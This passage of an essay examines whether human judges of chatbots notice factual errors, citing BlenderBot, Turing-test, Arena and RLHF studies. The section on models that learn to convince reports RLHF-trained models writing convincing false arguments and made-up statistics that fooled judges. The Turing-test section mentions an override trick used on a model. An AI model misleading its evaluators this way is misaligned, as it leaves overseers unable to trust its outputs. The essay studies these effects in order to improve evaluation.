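Facebook later tested bots on more specific topics. For *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (2021), crowdworkers played someone with a given interest, such as a tennis fan whose favourite player is Rafael Nadal. Each chat had 15 messages, seven from the worker and eight from the bot, which made it about as long as BlenderBot's chats. The worker marked whether each bot reply was consistent, engaging, knowledgeable or factually incorrect.

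The researchers compared two bots based on BART-Large, a language model with about 400 million parameters. One could search the web, and the other relied only on what it had learned in training. Workers assessed about 750 replies from each.

| Workers' assessment | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% |
| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% |
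| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% |

Workers marked factual errors in 7.1% of replies from the bot that could not search, or a little more than one error for every two chats. Chats of ordinary length can therefore bring out errors that the partner notices. These workers had an interest to discuss and a box that reminded them to look for errors, and either could have helped. The researchers did not test the same bots in chats that simply opened with "Hi!", so we don't know how much the topic contributed.

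The bot with search was also more engaging, whereas access to Wikipedia seemed to make BlenderBot less engaging. This is consistent with knowledge helping only when the partner wants it. But the two systems also found and used information differently, and a better system would have helped on any topic.

The difference in errors is less certain than the others. If the bots were equally accurate, a gap of 1.8 percentage points would still arise in about one experiment in seven. Even if the difference is real, it would barely affect pairwise votes. If errors were spread evenly, about 45% of chats without search and 35% of chats with it would contain at least one marked error. If judges always voted for the chat without an error, and split evenly when both or neither had one, the bot with search would win just 55% of comparisons.

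The researchers themselves also talked to the bots and published some of the worst results. The bot with search credited Bruno Mars with working on the song "Bodak Yellow" and attributed a research paper to the wrong people. As with Zaremba and Tobin, these errors appeared because someone asked about a particular song or paper.

A later paper, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), controlled the questions even more tightly. It compared its bot, which could search the web, with OpenAI's InstructGPT by asking both for the latest news on 300 subjects chosen at random from Wikipedia's list of current events for July 2022. Every question called for recent facts, so small talk could not hide a bot's outdated knowledge.

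The researchers also changed who judged each question. A small group of experts, who could look things up, decided which reply was more current, more specific and more truthful. They could declare a tie. Judges had to pick a winner when deciding which reply was more interesting and which was more sensible. A reply with outdated news counted as more current than one with no news, so a bot could not win on this question by leaving news out.

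This design exposes outdated knowledge well, but it cannot reveal most of BlenderBot's other faults, because a single reply cannot show that a bot forgets what its partner said or asks everyone about their hobbies. The questions also favour bots with web search, which is appropriate if users want news but less so if they want company.

### Five minutes to find the machine

Current models no longer make the mistakes that gave BlenderBot away, so we need a different test to see what short chats reveal about them. One is the Turing test, which is a pairwise comparison. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge chatted with a human and an AI model at the same time, on a split screen, and then decided which one was human. The judges held the conversations themselves and were looking for a weakness.

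Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. Games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages per conversation. Some of the models were told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73% of games when it had this persona, and in 36% when it didn't. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 56% and 38%. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23% of games.

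Even when their aim was to identify the machine, judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking the other speakers about their day or their jobs. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A clear purpose was not enough to get people away from light topics, perhaps because people usually make small talk when they chat with strangers online.

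Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Other kinds of question were more common, and those about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models can easily imitate descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because they have learned from a great deal of such text.

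This doesn't prove that strange messages work better. Judges chose their own questions, and those who thought of typing nonsense may have been better at the task in general. The students, for example, were more accurate than the Prolific participants with nearly every type of question. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, suggests that the students had more in common with the human speakers, such as knowledge of the campus, which they could use as a test. To find out whether strange messages work better, researchers would have to assign the questions at random.

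The judges' reasons also show why a Turing test cannot stand in for a test of quality. In some of the most accurate verdicts, the judge decided that a speaker had to be human because the speaker didn't know a certain fact. In a comparison of knowledge, the same ignorance should lose votes. GPT-4.5's 73% is evidence that it can pass for a person in a short chat, but it is not a good measure of how often it gets facts wrong.

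### More time and more questions

Five minutes may be too short to detect a good imitation, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific, who had to chat for a full 15 minutes. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 won 59% of these games, Llama 3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

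Llama's win rate fell from 65% in five-minute games with Prolific participants to 56% when similar people had more time, though given the number of games, that drop could be chance. ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Llama's drop doesn't show up if students are included, because it won 56% of the five-minute games across both groups. GPT-5 can't be compared across game lengths because it replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

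In the version with shorter games, judges identified Llama more accurately when games lasted longer, although there was no significant relationship across all the systems. They identified ELIZA less accurately in longer games. Judges could stop early, so those who recognised ELIZA immediately may have ended the game, leaving the long games to people who were unsure. Comparing chats that ended naturally at different lengths can therefore be misleading. It is safer to fix the length in advance, as Jones and Bergen did in the repeat.

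Segersven and Henttonen (2026) set no time limit in their study in Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context*, in which 36 people questioned a human and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. The researchers expected the model to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English in training and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but only 17 judges identified the human correctly, while 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

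With so few judges, the study could have missed a modest ability to spot the model. Each judge also asked only about five questions on average, while answering another participant's questions on the same screen. A test like this can therefore give the model fewer chances to fail than a 15-minute chat, even if it takes more than an hour.

Judges' accuracy again depended on what they looked for. Segersven and Henttonen classified 178 judgements, one made after each question, by the judge's main reason. They scored each type of reason by subtracting the number of wrong judgements from the number of right ones and dividing by the total, so guessing would score 0.

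| Main reason for the judgement | Number of judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known abilities and limits of AI models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Memories, feelings or tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Physical surroundings and sensations | 14 | 0.00 |
| Fit with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Style of language | 58 | −0.35 |

Judges who relied on the style of language did worse than chance. On 23 occasions, they explicitly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and unsure six times. The model had instructions to write casually and make its answers about as long as the human's, which removed two of the easiest clues.

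Reasons based on AI's abilities scored highest, but not quite significantly above chance. This result is at least consistent with Jones and Bergen's finding that the best judges tried things an ordinary conversation partner would not.

Only six of the 36 judges ever gave how well an answer fit with earlier ones as their main reason for a choice. A longer conversation can reveal contradictions between a chatbot's answers, but only to judges who compare them, and most of these judges seem to have assessed each new pair of answers on its own.

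## Whether judges notice false statements

Judges may not notice when a bot says something false. ACUTE-Eval includes a question about which of two speakers is more knowledgeable, which should reward attention to facts. Li and colleagues asked it about the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, which are on assigned subjects.

Judges compared the four bots described earlier, which composed or picked their replies with or without Wikipedia, with one another and with people.

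| Comparison | Judged more knowledgeable | Preferred for a long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Picking bot with Wikipedia against picking bot without | 49% | 52% |
| People against picking bot without Wikipedia | 48% | 48% |
| People against picking bot with Wikipedia | 47% | 62% |
| Picking bot without Wikipedia against composing bot with it | 54% | 64% |
| Picking bot with Wikipedia against composing bot with it | 70% | 63% |

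With a few hundred votes, the first three knowledge results would be ties. People who could search Wikipedia and were asked to be knowledgeable did no better than a bot that couldn't look anything up.

This suggests that judges were assessing how knowledgeable a speaker sounded. To a judge who doesn't know when the Eiffel Tower opened, a bot that says 1899 sounds as well informed as one that correctly says 1889.

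But the bot without Wikipedia still used sentences that people had written, and Li and colleagues' bots had learned from people who had Wikipedia open. Many of its replies may therefore have been true and informative, in which case the judges were right to call a tie. The judges' votes on knowledge also didn't simply follow their preferences. They preferred people to the picking bot with Wikipedia, but did not find the people more knowledgeable. Access to Wikipedia also raised the picking bot's win rate over the composing bot on knowledge from 54% to 70%, but barely changed how often judges preferred it.

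Li and colleagues did not count false statements, so their data can't show whether judges recognised knowledge or only its usual signs, such as names and dates. Finding out requires experiments that vary whether an answer is true separately from how it is written.

### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the style of replies by giving five language models hidden instructions, including one to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive and another to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked whether each reply contained a factual error, and the researchers checked about 60 replies in each style themselves. The table leaves out replies in which the model refused the task.

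| Instruction to the model | Replies with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive replies, where the researchers found the most. They found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious replies, but at about a tenth of it in assertive ones.

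With only about 60 replies per style, the differences between the researchers' own three figures could be due to chance. The cautious replies were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the researchers and the crowd on assertive replies is too large to be due to chance. The researchers knew what they were testing and concede that their checks are not strictly unbiased, though they would have had to report many errors that weren't there to produce a gap this large.

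The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of replies and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. They had to look for seven kinds of error in that time, so they can't have looked up much.

Another test suggests that people's general impression of a reply affects how many errors they see in it. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues included replies that the same model had written for a different prompt, which should have been no less true. Crowdworkers correctly marked these replies as irrelevant, but also marked more factual errors in them. Such an effect may well also lead people to overlook errors in replies they like.

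A separate group rated the replies' overall quality from 1 to 5. Replies that seemed more assertive tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run either way, because good replies may also seem more assertive. In the earlier round, a factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal did. Different people marked the errors, so the raters may have missed them or not minded them.

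### Long falsehoods and short truths

Separating these two explanations requires asking the same kind of judges both which answer is better and which is more accurate. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, did this with deliberately flawed answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, then edited the answers by hand where needed. Some answers contained factual errors, some contained spelling or grammar mistakes, and each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words.

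For a question about dealing with stress, the answer with minor factual errors recommends ten hours of sleep and meditation with an invented professional called John Zen. The answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Judges could be suspicious of the second answer without looking anything up.

Wu and Aji paid 377 crowdworkers to judge 5,280 pairs of answers. They also had 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judge 200 of the pairs. They report the results as chess-style ratings. The table converts these into the correct 100-word answer's expected win rate against some of the others, counting a tie as half a win.

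| Correct 100-word answer against | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error, same length | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors, same length | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors, same length | 59% | 83% |
| Grammar mistakes, same length | 61% | 58% |
| Correct, half the length | 67% | 68% |

Crowdworkers penalized an answer more for being half as long than for being full of major errors. They would therefore choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one about 58% of the time, compared with 31% for experts. The experts' figures are less precise because some versions of the answers appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

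Careless clicking explains some of this, since it pulls every win rate towards 50%. Agreement between the crowdworkers and the experts was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08. But carelessness can't explain all of it, because it would also have weakened the effect of length. Judges can see a difference in length at a glance, but they have to read the answers to find the errors.

In a second round, Wu and Aji asked separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language. If crowdworkers had noticed the errors but cared more about other things, they should still have rated the flawed answers lower on accuracy. Yet when both answers were short, crowdworkers gave the correct one and the one with several major errors nearly the same accuracy rating, equivalent to a 51% win rate. The experts did much better. This suggests that the crowdworkers did not notice the errors.

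These results also give realistic values for *q*, the chance in the dilution formula that a judge who sees the error picks the bot that didn't make it. For several major errors, *q* is about 59% for the crowdworkers and 83% for the experts. If such errors appeared in a fifth of pairs and the bots were otherwise equal, researchers would need about 6,000 votes from these crowdworkers to detect the difference reliably, but only about 450 from the experts.

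### Bots that learn to convince

How easily judges notice an error also depends on how the chatbot was trained. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train one model on human votes to predict which replies people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that this model scores its replies highly. If people reward answers that look right, the chatbot can learn to make wrong answers look right too.

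Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Judges marked one output at a time and earned more for correct verdicts.

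Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using votes from Arena and the other using people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because that is roughly how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
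|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved more of the models' outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the second row, judges ended up doing worse than chance.

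The judges put in as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The difference was in what the models wrote. Before training, the question-answering model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which is easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about academic publishing, and the judge cited them as the reason for agreeing.

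When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled judges far less often. The problem therefore probably came from the flawed reward rather than from training itself.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and judges did not compare pairs, so the figures don't translate directly into win rates. But they show that the chance of noticing an error depends on more than the judge. If a developer trains on votes, the remaining errors may be the ones voters tend to miss.

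### Votes on current assistants

Today's assistants make far fewer errors than the bots in these experiments, but people also ask them for far more facts. In its July 2026 audit of claims in users' conversations, Arena found that replies in ordinary text chats contained five checkable claims on average, and that 87% of such claims were true. If each claim independently had a 13% chance of being false, about half of replies with five claims would contain at least one error (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Many of these errors would be trivial, since Arena's checking is pedantic.

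If voters noticed errors and voted against them, the most popular models would tend to be the most accurate. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factual accuracy scores. Most of the models ranked highest by votes lost points when accuracy counted for more. People generally preferred Anthropic's models at the time, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate. Preference scores had been rising over time for nearly every company's models, but only OpenAI's models had also become steadily more accurate.

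A correlation can be weak even if voters notice errors. They may care more about whether a reply solves their problem, or the models' accuracy may be too similar to affect their rankings much. Arena suggests that a long reply full of facts can also win the vote because it seems comprehensive, even though some of its facts are wrong.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations in which users had chosen between replies. Only 12 contained factual claims, because most users wanted recommendations, emotional support or opinions. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error. The errors were mostly plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Two concerned health, including an underestimate of deaths in pregnancy in the United States. In two cases, the user chose the reply with the most mistakes.

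This sample is too small to estimate how often users prefer the less accurate reply. Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but the company sells the work of professional annotators and so has an interest in discrediting amateur votes. In one example that is easy to check, the winning reply stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

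### Citations that do not support the claim

Many assistants now search the web and cite sources. This should help readers catch errors if they open the sources, but those who don't may treat the citation itself as evidence. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12,000 votes by Arena users comparing such assistants in spring 2025. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to judge whether each cited web page supported the claim attached to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

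They then added the number of citations of each kind to a Bradley–Terry model, the same way Arena adjusts for style. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. With either kind, an assistant with an advantage of one unit on the study's normalized scale would get about 57% of the votes against an otherwise equal assistant. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

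Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages loosely related to the claim, and in others the assistant drew a conclusion that differed subtly from its source. A user would notice only by opening the page and reading it carefully.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Replies with more citations may also be better in other ways that voters were rewarding. However, an experiment supports the idea that citations themselves are persuasive. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers more when there were citations, even random ones. They trusted answers less when they had checked the citations, though people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

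### The case for trusting voters

Arena's founders tested the quality of its votes in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site's method. Graduate students at Berkeley rejudged 160 randomly selected battles without knowing which model had written which reply. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle. Every battle was between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models.

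| Agreement between | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Users and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Users and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

The paper concludes that the votes are of decent quality, since users agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other. It attributes the gap mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

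Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles whoever judged them. Against Llama 2, users gave it an 81% win rate and the first expert 89%. Leaving ties aside, two people who voted at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time (0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.11), slightly more often than the users and the expert did. By the same calculation, even the two experts agreed only a little more often than chance would predict in the GPT-3.5 battles. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well users judge an individual pair of replies.

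The win rates are a better defence of users' votes. Users and experts agreed that GPT-4 Turbo was the better model in both match-ups, though its win rate was lower among users (76% to 81%) than among experts (83% to 89%). If voters' mistakes are random, they shrink a lead without reversing it, and more votes can make up for the loss. This does not hold for mistakes that all point the same way, such as trusting the more assertive reply.

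Miroyan and colleagues made a similar check of 100 votes on assistants with web search. With ties excluded, three experts agreed with users 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Miroyan and colleagues argue that disagreement is partly legitimate because only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted.

The result of another experiment they ran was more favorable to voters than the citation result. They entered the same Gemini 2.5 Pro model in Arena's ordinary text ranking with and without web search, and hid the citations so that voters couldn't reward them. Over 544 battles, the two versions were about equally popular overall, but users significantly preferred the version with search when they wanted to look up a fact.

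Wikipedia did not help BlenderBot in conversations that were mostly small talk, but these voters had asked their own questions and wanted the answers, so the extra knowledge mattered to them. However, the replies based on web searches typically contained more precise dates, names and statistics, and voters may have rewarded that precision without knowing whether the details were right.

Occasional mistakes can decide a ranking when the leaders are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of Arena's votes could change which model came first. According to MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, many of the most influential votes may have been user errors, and in some cases the voter chose the model that clearly did worse. On another ranking, which used expert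 judges and carefully written prompts, the researchers had to remove about 3% of the votes to change the leader.

### Time, expertise and sources

People can find difficult errors if they have enough time. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The judges had three minutes for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read, and they were wrong about 40% of the time even on answers the model gave before its training. The judges also worked alone, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

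Expertise helps most when it concerns the subject of the conversation. One user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* knew a great deal about Italian comics and kept challenging the assistant until it made something up. This knowledge helped the user both draw out the error and recognise it. Wu and Aji's experts weren't specialists in the subjects they judged, but they took about two minutes per pair and noticed far more major errors than the crowdworkers did. Their extra care made almost no difference when an answer contained a single minor error, such as an invented name.

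In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, participants who trusted it more were less accurate, and those who knew more about chatbots were more accurate. The chatbot's warmth made no significant difference. So not every feature of style hides errors the way assertiveness seems to.

How much sources help judges notice false statements depends on the form in which they are given. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for people checking AI-generated answers about a document. Some people had only the full document, some also had passages picked out by a search program, and some had an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The passages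 worked well for simple checks, while the researchers suggest that the full document may be better for complicated ones.

Sources also don't help judges who ignore them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who had to verify statements did no better with a list of search results than with no help, and the researchers suspect that participants may not have used the list. When an AI assistant gave its own verdict with evidence and reasoning, people paid attention but tended to accept the verdict even when it was wrong.

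## Whether changing the subject wins votes

A chatbot can avoid making a false statement by changing the subject. BlenderBot's developers noticed that it often changed the subject instead of going deeper into a topic. They thought this might be because its training data included PersonaChat, whose conversations jump between topics.

BlenderBot's developers did not test this observation. They did not report how often the bot changed the subject or whether it won more votes when it did, and they had no otherwise identical version that stayed on topic.

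Suppose someone asks a chatbot who designed the Sydney Opera House, and it replies by asking whether they like to travel. This wins votes only if the bot would have answered wrongly, the judge would have noticed, and the judge minds the question about travel less than a wrong answer. Judges often miss false statements, so changing the subject may seldom help.

### Bots built to change the subject

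The nearest thing to a test comes from safety research. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tried to stop the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot from saying offensive things. They gave seven versions of the bot a filter, a separate program that checked both the partner's message and the bot's planned reply. If the filter flagged either, the bot asked whether the partner wanted to talk about something else and proposed a topic chosen at random from a list of 1,087. When one person told a filtered bot that they made fun of old people, it suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan.

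Three more versions had no filter but learned to suggest a new subject themselves. In their training data, the researchers had replaced the replies in offensive exchanges with suggestions like these. Another version learned to give a bland apology instead, saying it wasn't sure what to say and thanking the partner for sharing.

Crowdworkers then chatted normally with each bot. Judges compared these chats with those of the original BlenderBot and chose which speaker they would prefer to have a long conversation with. The researchers also measured how often most of the bots used the standard change of subject in these chats.

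| Version of BlenderBot | Replies that changed the subject | Win rate over the original |
|---|---|---|
| Older filter for offensive language | 4.9% | 55% |
| Newer filter for offensive language | 2.6% | 45% |
| Newer filter, with extra training data | 0.3% | 51% |
| Filter trained on attempts to provoke bots | 0.3% | 47% |
| Filter for sensitive topics | 8.0% | 37% |
| Filters for sensitive topics and offensive language | 8.0% | 50% |
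| Filters for sensitive topics and provocation | 4.8% | 51% |
| Trained to change the subject | 0.0% | 46% |
| Trained to change the subject, with extra data | 0.5% | 49% |
| Trained to change the subject from the outset | 0.0% | 45% |
| Trained to apologise blandly | Not reported | 40% |

Only the win rates of 37% and 40% differ significantly from a tie. Xu and colleagues conclude from the bots that scored 46% and 40% that changing the subject is more engaging than a bland apology. They suggest that this is because a new topic is an interesting way to start a conversation.

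But the bot that scored 46% changed the subject in 0.0% of its replies in those chats. It had learned to change the subject after offensive messages, and its partners were evidently polite. Judges therefore saw almost no changes of subject, so the bot's score doesn't show whether judges like them.

The difference between 46% and 40% could also be due to chance. In this study, a win rate of 40% differed significantly from a tie, but 45% did not. If every comparison had the same number of votes, that number was therefore between about 100 and 400. A six-point gap between two bots is not significant anywhere in that range.

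The bland apology may not have caused the other bot's defeat. On openings taken from small talk between crowdworkers, this bot apologised only 1.2% of the time. At that rate, about 8% of chats with seven bot replies would contain an apology. Even if every judge who read one had voted for the original BlenderBot, the other bot's win rate would have dropped only to 46%. The bot may have apologised more often with live partners, or its training may have made its other replies worse.

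The two bots that changed the subject in 8.0% of their replies are more informative, but their results conflict. If chats had seven bot replies and the changes were spread at random, about 44% of chats would contain at least one change. A win rate of 37% would then mean that judges who saw a change of subject chose that bot only about 21% of the time, while a win rate of 50% would mean that they didn't mind. Xu and colleagues could not explain why adding a second filter seemed to help.

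The topics that the first bot avoided may have lost it more votes. Its filter flagged politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, sex and relationships, so it dropped topics that partners had often raised themselves. A partner who mentioned their church, for example, could reasonably be annoyed if the bot suggested discussing Cheetos instead. But the bot with two filters had the same rule, and its partners seem to have raised flagged topics about equally often.

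Across all ten bots with a reported rate of changing the subject, the correlation between that rate and how often they won is −0.13, which is close to zero. The three bots with rates between 2.6% and 4.9% won an average of 50% of comparisons.

These results are consistent with judges tolerating an occasional change of subject, but they don't show that changing the subject wins votes, since no bot did significantly better than the original. They also test a different behaviour from the one BlenderBot's developers had noticed. The filtered bots openly asked to talk about something else, usually something unrelated, whereas BlenderBot slipped from one everyday topic to another. The original presumably kept doing so throughout the study, so both bots in each comparison had the same habit. A proper test would compare two versions of a bot that differ only in how often they slip between topics,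 in chats where people ask questions that are hard for the bot to answer.

### Labelling every reply

Another approach is to mark each change of subject in ordinary chats and see whether people liked those chats less. Finch and colleagues did this in their 2022 study, part of which compared the sensitivity of several methods, including their own, ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation).

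The researchers first had ten students try six bots, then dropped two because they did so badly. One of these, CEM, had been designed to show empathy. When a student asked what it did for work, it replied, "I am sure you will do great!" Its average quality rating was 1.1 out of 5. The students held only 12 chats with CEM, but users evidently give low ratings to a bot that answers everything with encouragement.

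The four remaining bots came from different lines of research:

- Blender2, a successor to BlenderBot, which the researchers used without its web search
- Blender-Decode, a BlenderBot that picked whichever of its candidate replies contradicted the conversation least
- BART-FiD-RAG, which looked up information before replying
- Emora, a former Alexa Prize winner that relied partly on handwritten rules

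Forty-six students held 400 chats with these bots, 100 with each. The chats had no assigned topic and averaged 30.3 turns, counting both speakers. Students rated each chat after it ended, and after every second chat they also chose the better of the two.

Professional annotators then read the chats and answered yes-or-no questions about each bot reply. The researchers divided the 16 questions into eight tasks so that nobody had to keep all of them in mind. Before starting a task, annotators practised on three conversations that the researchers had written or altered to include typical faults. They could do the task only if they made few enough mistakes on the third.

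Four of the questions cover whether a reply ignores what the partner has just said, interrupts the topic with unrelated information, introduces a new topic, or follows up on the partner's last message. These labels can overlap. If a partner says, "I've told you everything about my cat, what about you?", a bot that starts talking about its garden introduces a new topic without ignoring the partner. If the partner has just said that the cat died, the same reply introduces a new topic and also ignores the partner.

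The table gives the approximate rates of the main faults across the four bots.

| Fault | Share of bot replies |
|---|---|
| Contradicts common sense | 15–20% |
| Interrupts with something irrelevant | 10–20% |
| Ignores what the partner has just said | 10% |
| Lacks empathy or misreads an emotion | 5–15% |
| Contradicts itself or the partner, or repeats information | 5% |
| Is impossible to understand | Under 1% |

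In a typical chat, each bot replied about 15 times and ignored its partner in about 1.5 of those replies. Blender2 used factual knowledge in about 20% of its replies and made factual errors in fewer than 1% of all its replies. The bots said offensive things very rarely or never, though their partners were cooperative.

Finch and colleagues tested how well each label predicted the students' ratings and choices. For example, they checked whether students preferred the chat in which the bot ignored them less often. The labels came from annotators rather than the students, so one person's general impression could not influence both the labels and the judgments they were meant to predict.

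Finch and colleagues describe irrelevant replies, replies that ignored the partner, contradictions, repetition and a lack of empathy as substantially related to quality. Violations of common sense were among the best predictors, while factual errors, and labels about knowledge in general, were poor ones. Topic switches are not among the labels they describe as substantially related to quality.

This suggests that how a bot introduces a new topic matters more than whether it does. People seem to dislike a reply that ignores what they have said, so a bot would gain little by changing the subject in the middle of a question. Changing it at a natural pause would do little harm, since people can welcome a new topic once they have finished with the old one.

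The weak result for factual errors fits the earlier evidence that people often overlook them. But Blender2's errors were also too rare to explain much of the difference between its chats, even if people hated the errors.

With 32 chats per bot, all six pairs of bots differed significantly in labelled factual errors, and five did in labelled topic switches. Annotators' choices of the better conversation, a less sensitive measure, showed a significant difference for only one pair. Two bots could therefore differ considerably in accuracy and in how readily they introduced new topics without either being a clear winner.

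All of this is correlational. A chat may go badly because the bot ignores its partner, or the partner may write dull messages that give the bot nothing to respond to and then rate the chat poorly. Partners also change the subject. In one trial chat, Blender2 said that it hadn't been to church in a long time, then that it had probably never been to a church service. The student didn't comment on the contradiction and asked what the bot did for fun.

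### Staying on a topic in the Alexa Prize

In the first Alexa Prize competition, bots that stayed on a topic got better ratings, the opposite of what we would expect if changing the subject won votes. Guo, Metallinou and colleagues (2018), in *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots*, analysed tens of thousands of chats between Alexa users and 15 bots. Alexa assigned each user a bot at random, and after the chat the user rated it from one to five stars on whether they would like to talk to it again.

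The researchers trained a program to assign each message to a topic such as music or politics. They then looked for stretches of at least two consecutive exchanges (a user's message and the bot's reply) in which both speakers stayed on the same topic. A bot's topical depth is the average length of these stretches. In one example, the user suggests music, names Bob Dylan as a favourite, hears some facts about him, and then asks to talk about politics.

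Guo and colleagues compared the order of the bots on each measure with their order by average rating. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Measure | Correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|
| Topical depth | 0.71 |
| Length of the whole conversation | 0.58 |
| Number of topics sustained per conversation | 0.51 |
| Even coverage of topics across conversations | 0.29 |
| Share of incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate replies | −0.72 |

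Bots that stayed on a topic longer tended to get better ratings. Guo and colleagues conclude that users are more satisfied when a bot can sustain a topic, and that depth matters more than the length of the conversation. The second conclusion is weakly supported, because with only 15 bots, the correlation of 0.71 for depth is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.9, which easily includes the 0.58 for length.

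Users also gave better ratings to bots that covered more topics in a conversation, provided that each topic lasted for at least two exchanges. A longer chat leaves room both to stay on a topic and to cover several. Changing the subject after every message lowers both scores, but a bot that talks about films for five minutes and then about sport does well on both.

Depth may also be a result of good replies rather than a cause of good ratings. When a bot talks nonsense about Bob Dylan and the user suggests politics instead, the stretch on music ends and the bot's depth score falls, even though the bot didn't change the subject. Bots with few bad replies would then have longer stretches and better ratings even if users didn't care about depth.

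The topic program's mistakes add further uncertainty. On a set of questions and remarks from Alexa users, it correctly labeled about 65% of those with a real topic. Random mistakes like these would normally weaken a correlation, so they are unlikely to have created this one.

*Conversational AI* (2018), an account of the competition, reports that a simple combination of such measures, including depth, correlated with users' ratings at 0.66. It also reports a correlation of 0.93 between users' ranking of the bots and that of Amazon employees who had volunteered as judges. The ratings are therefore unlikely to have reflected only users' whims.

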